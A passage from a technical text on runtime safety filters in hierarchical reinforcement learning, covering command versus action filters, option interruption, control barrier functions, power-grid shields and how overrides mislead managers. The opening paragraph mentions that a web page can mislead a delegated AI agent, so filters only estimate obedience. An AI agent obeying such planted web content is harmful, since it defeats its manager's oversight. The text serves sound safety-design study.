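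Delegating to another agent leaves the most unspecified. The instruction "Prepare the sales report" does not specify which files the agent may read or whom it may contact. The manager can add "do not send anything outside the company", but the second agent must interpret that too, and a web page may mislead it just as one may mislead the first agent. Unless something restricts the second agent's tool calls, the manager's filter can only estimate the chance that the agent will obey.

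## Adding a check while the worker acts

A filter can use only the information available when the manager issues a command. Suppose a command takes a robot 20 steps to carry out, and at each step a forklift has a 1% chance of stopping on the route ahead. The chance that this happens before the robot arrives is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. If the filter assumes a clear route, it will approve the command, and the robot may drive into the forklift. A filter that allows for a forklift at every step has to reject the command, even though the route stays clear about 82% of the time.

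A check during execution avoids this choice because it needs only a safe response to the hazard that appears. If a filter approves a command only once, that command must be safe whatever hazard appears later.

### Three ways to use late information

The designer can shorten the commands so that the filter runs more often, let the manager interrupt a command and choose again, or leave the command in place and filter the worker's individual actions. The table compares these responses over the robot's 20 steps.

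| Design | Checks | Most steps the worker takes between the hazard and the next check | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 20-step command | 1 | 19 | A route that stays clear |
| Four 5-step commands | 4 | 4 | A safe command after every fifth step |
| Interruption | 20 | 0 | A safe option wherever the manager might interrupt |
| Action filter | 20 | 0 | A safe action in every state the robot enters |

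Shorter commands reduce the average delay before the next check from about 9.5 steps to 2. They don't make the forklift less likely to appear, and they require the manager to make four decisions. Interruption and action filtering respond fastest but need a check at every step, so they give up the saving that made filtering commands attractive.

### Interrupting an option

Researchers first studied interruption as a way to earn more reward. Sutton and colleagues showed in 1999 that a manager with fixed options does at least as well if it leaves an option whenever switching has a higher expected value than continuing. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the proof to agents that maximise their long-run reward per step. In one of its grid worlds, the options led only to hallways, so an agent that could not interrupt them needed random moves to get from a hallway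 to the goal. An agent that could interrupt them could head for a hallway and leave the option when it passed the goal.

Klissarov and colleagues describe a version in which the manager compares its options every $k$ steps. They warn that when the agent also learns its options, the options can shrink until each lasts a single step.

These results concern reward, and the manager's value estimates may not reflect a hazard that has only just appeared. For safety, the filter can repeat its test on the rest of the current option after each step. If the option fails the test, the manager switches to one that passes. This requires a safe option to be available wherever the test might fail, and the robot on the narrow bridge did not have one. "Stop and wait" is often enough for a slow wheeled robot, but not for an aircraft that has to keep moving.

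Whether a check prevents harm also depends on what triggers it. Klissarov and colleagues describe JARVIS-1, a Minecraft agent whose language-model planner abandons a subgoal and plans again when feedback from the game signals an error. This helps the agent finish its task, but an error signal may arrive only after the harm has occurred.

### Control barrier functions

An action filter changes only the dangerous steps and leaves the command in place. Many such filters use a control barrier function (CBF), which limits how quickly a system may approach danger. Let $b(s)$ be zero or more in the permitted states and negative elsewhere, and let the system move according to $\dot s = f(s) + g(s)a$, where $a$ is the action. The function $b$ is a control barrier function if, in every permitted state, some available action satisfies

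$$\nabla b(s) \cdot \big(f(s) + g(s)a\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(b(s)\big).$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which $b$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. So $b$ may fall quickly far from danger, where it is large, but may not fall at the boundary, where it is zero. A filter that enforces the inequality at every moment therefore keeps the system in the permitted states.

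For a robot that can set its speed directly, $b$ can be the distance to a wall in metres. With $\alpha(b) = b$, the robot may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, and at up to 0.5 metres per second from 0.5 metres away.

A car has momentum, so distance alone is not enough. If its brakes can slow it at 4 metres per second squared, a suitable function is its distance $x$ from the wall minus its stopping distance:

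$$b = x - \frac{v^2}{8}.$$

Full braking keeps this value constant, so a car that starts with $b \ge 0$ can always avoid the wall. The earlier car, travelling at 10 metres per second with 12 metres to go, has a $b$ of −0.5, so it cannot stop in time.

### Skills with a barrier on every action

Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, used barrier functions to control groups of simulated cars. Each car's manager picks one of five skills: keep a steady speed, speed up, slow down, or change lane to the left or right. The manager's reward includes a penalty for violations, but no filter blocks its choices. A skill ends when the car reaches the skill's target or time runs out.

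The hard constraints apply to the worker. At every step, it chooses its steering and acceleration by solving a small optimisation problem. Barrier constraints keep the car on the road and at a distance from other vehicles that grows with its speed. Further constraints pull the car towards the skill's target, but the solver may break these for a penalty. If a lane change conflicts with safety, the car gives up progress on it. Training adjusts the penalties and how strongly the barriers act.

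This design can respond to obstacles that appear partway through a skill. In the simulator, a car that crashes or reaches its destination stays in place for two seconds, and any car that hits it fails. The barriers account for the stationary car as soon as it is in sensor range.

Ahmad and colleagues trained the system on five road layouts with 15 to 40 cars. A car succeeds if it reaches its destination without crashing or leaving the road. The success rates below are averages over five random seeds, with five episodes per seed. The comparison methods used penalties or limits on average cost.

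| Road layout | Full method | Manager chooses skills at random | Worker without barriers | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 99% | 94% | 0% | 48% |
| Intersection | 97% | 86% | 14% | 73% |
| Roundabout | 99% | 68% | 0% | 85% |
| Bottleneck | 99% | 65% | 0% | 75% |
| Tollgate | 99% | 91% | 0% | 11% |

The manager's choices still mattered with the barriers active. When it chose at random, up to 35% of the cars failed. These failures may include cars that ran out of time as well as cars that crashed.

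The results without barriers probably overstate the effect of removing them, because the researchers also replaced the learned worker with a conventional controller that ignored safety. In a milder test, they switched off the road-boundary constraints at random half the time, and the success rate fell to between 55% and 92%.

The method's safety proof assumes that the constraints hold when they first apply and that the worker satisfies them all from then on. The definition of a barrier function guarantees an action that satisfies each constraint on its own, but not one that satisfies several at once. For example, a car might have to brake to avoid the vehicle ahead but keep its speed to avoid the one behind. The barriers also rely on a simplified model of the car that differs from the simulator's physics.

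These assumptions did not always hold. When Ahmad and colleagues narrowed the lanes from 3.5 to 3.25 metres, success at the intersection fell from 97% to 90%. Some cars got stuck while changing lanes and ran out of time, which is a normal result of putting safety first. Others hit the edge of the road, which the constraints should have prevented.

### Vetoes on a power grid

If a simulator is available, the filter can try out an action before allowing it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested this with a policy that can disconnect a power line or leave the grid as it is. A shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and vetoes it if any line would exceed its loading limit. A loading of 1.0 is the most a line can safely carry.

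Malik trained the policies on a small grid and tested four variants on a much larger one without retraining. Each episode lasted at most 200 steps.

| Variant | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Average vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level policy, no shield | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Hierarchy only | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Hierarchy and shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

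This test does not support Malik's conclusion that reliable control needs both hierarchy and a shield. All four variants survived every episode, and the full system's peak loading was only 0.01 lower than the simplest policy's. Unless the paper states otherwise, its averages cover only five episodes. The shield did lower the hierarchical policy's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87.

The differences were clearer in a second test, in which Malik forced a line out of service on the small grid and averaged the results over 20 episodes. The single-level policy survived for about 50 steps without the shield and 158 with it, while the hierarchical policy with the shield survived all 200. The shield intervened 0.25 times per episode with the hierarchical policy and 23.6 times with the single-level one, so most of the full system's advantage probably came from better proposals. Without a test of the hierarchical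 policy alone, it isn't clear how much the shield contributed.

The shielded single-level policy also reached an average peak loading of 1.14, well above the limit, probably because the outage had left no safe choice. When the shield vetoes a proposal, it leaves the grid unchanged, which may also overload a line.

The paper gives conflicting figures for the full system's average veto count on the large grid (10.0 and 12.4) and for the veto threshold (1.0 and 0.98). The policy makes a new proposal at every step, so the experiment tests a filter on actions and provides little evidence about commands that last many steps.

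### How overrides mislead the manager

Once a filter can override the worker, the manager's predictions about that worker may be wrong. Suppose an action filter in the 3×3 grid replaces any move into the unsafe centre with staying put. The manager tells the shortest-path worker to go from 4 to 6. The worker proposes moving into the centre at every step, so the robot never leaves cell 4. If the manager's records show that this worker always reaches 6 in two moves, it may keep issuing the same command.

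This mistake is harmless in the grid, but it can make a command filter fail. The filter may have approved a command because the worker would finish in $K$, where another safe command is available. If overrides delay the worker until a time limit expires, it may return control outside $K$, such as halfway across a road. The command filter therefore has to predict how the worker and the action filter behave together.

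Training the worker with the action filter in place can also help. Under the distance reward described earlier, standing at 4 for ten moves scores −20. The detour through 1, 2 and 3 scores about −4.65 over the same ten moves, even if the robot waits at 6 once it arrives, so the worker can learn to take it. The designer then has to measure the worker's success rates again.

An override can still affect a worker after the override ends. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone that had to avoid other aircraft when its information about them was late or missing. A neural network with a memory steered the drone, and a supervisor sometimes took over briefly. The network kept updating its memory during these overrides, using observations from manoeuvres it had not chosen. When it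 regained control, its memory held less usable information about the task, and the risk of collision was higher.

The network already received the drone's actual turns as input, but this information alone did not solve the problem. Conrad and colleagues designed three networks that also took account of the interruptions. The best one had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard network and 69% fewer mission failures caused by interruptions, and it performed just as well on flights without them. For workers with a memory, a manager's estimate of success may therefore have to depend on recent overrides as well as the drone's current position.

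### Dead ends beyond the next step

An action filter with a short look-ahead can allow a series of safe steps that leads to an unavoidable violation. In the grid where a conveyor belt runs from 7 through 8 into the centre, suppose the manager sends the robot from 4 to 8 and tells it to wait there. A one-step filter allows the move to 7 because that cell is safe. It then allows the move to 8, where no safe action is left. A command filter that checks the whole trip would reject the command before the robot left cell 4. The one-step shield in the town experiments of Ascari and colleagues had a similar weakness.

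An action filter can avoid dead ends if it uses a stricter definition of safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) counts an action as safe only if some policy could then keep the system within its limits forever. The filter replaces any unsafe action with a safe one at the edge of the allowed range, so it would block the move to 7.

### When a perfect action filter costs no performance

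*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter need not reduce performance, though many researchers expect filtering to do so because it restricts what the agent can do. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of permitted states in which some policy can keep the system forever. This is the set $K$ for a manager that chooses every action. An action is safe if all its possible next states lie in $\Omega^*$, and $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contains the safe actions in state $s$. A perfect filter $\phi$ leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one.

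If the agent can propose any action, the actions that it can carry out are exactly those in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$. For any estimate $V$ of the value of future states, it follows that

$$\sup_{a \in A}\Big\{r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)\big]\Big\} = \sup_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big]\Big\}.$$

An agent that learns with the filter (left-hand side) has the same best achievable reward as one that chooses only among safe actions (right-hand side). If training finds the best policy with the filter, that policy is also the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays on after training.

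The theorem has several other assumptions:

- Every run starts in $\Omega^*$.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time.
- The rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists.

The comparison also includes only policies that are always safe. An agent allowed to cut through the centre of the grid can still reach 6 sooner.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car with five random seeds. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, to see whether the car could reach a safe stop. With this filter, the car had no violations during training. The other filter used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than either comparison method. With both filters, the final reward was at least as high as with the comparison methods.

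A hierarchical system may not fully benefit from this result. The best safe policy in the 3×3 grid takes the robot from 4 to 6 in four moves, but the shortest-path worker with an action filter never reaches 6 if its policy is frozen. If the worker keeps learning, the manager's environment changes, which breaks one of the theorem's assumptions at the manager's level.

### When one check makes the other redundant

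An action filter is redundant if the command filter's model covers everything that could happen before the worker returns control to the manager. This includes which hazards might appear, how the worker would respond to them and where it might stop. Such coverage may be realistic for a short movement inside a locked robot cell, but it is much less so for a trip across a busy warehouse.

An action filter makes a command filter redundant for safety if, at every step, it has current information and can keep the system safe from then on. It does not need the manager's command or the whole of $\Omega^*$. A smaller set is enough if the filter can keep the system inside it, although the filter will then block more actions. For a rule with memory, such as the badge rule, the filter also needs the automaton's state.

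The action filter must also detect new hazards early enough for the worker to avoid them. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds on a car travelling at 10 metres per second. If an obstacle appears just after a check, the car travels 1 metre before the next one and then needs 12.5 metres to stop. The filter can guarantee a stop only if obstacles always appear at least 13.5 metres ahead. If they might appear 6 metres ahead, the car has to slow to about 6.5 metres per second.

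Even with a perfect action filter, the manager needs information about which commands the filtered worker can complete. The frozen shortest-path worker, for example, can get from 4 to 6 only if the manager sends it through intermediate subgoals. Otherwise the robot stays at 4, where it is safe but makes no progress.
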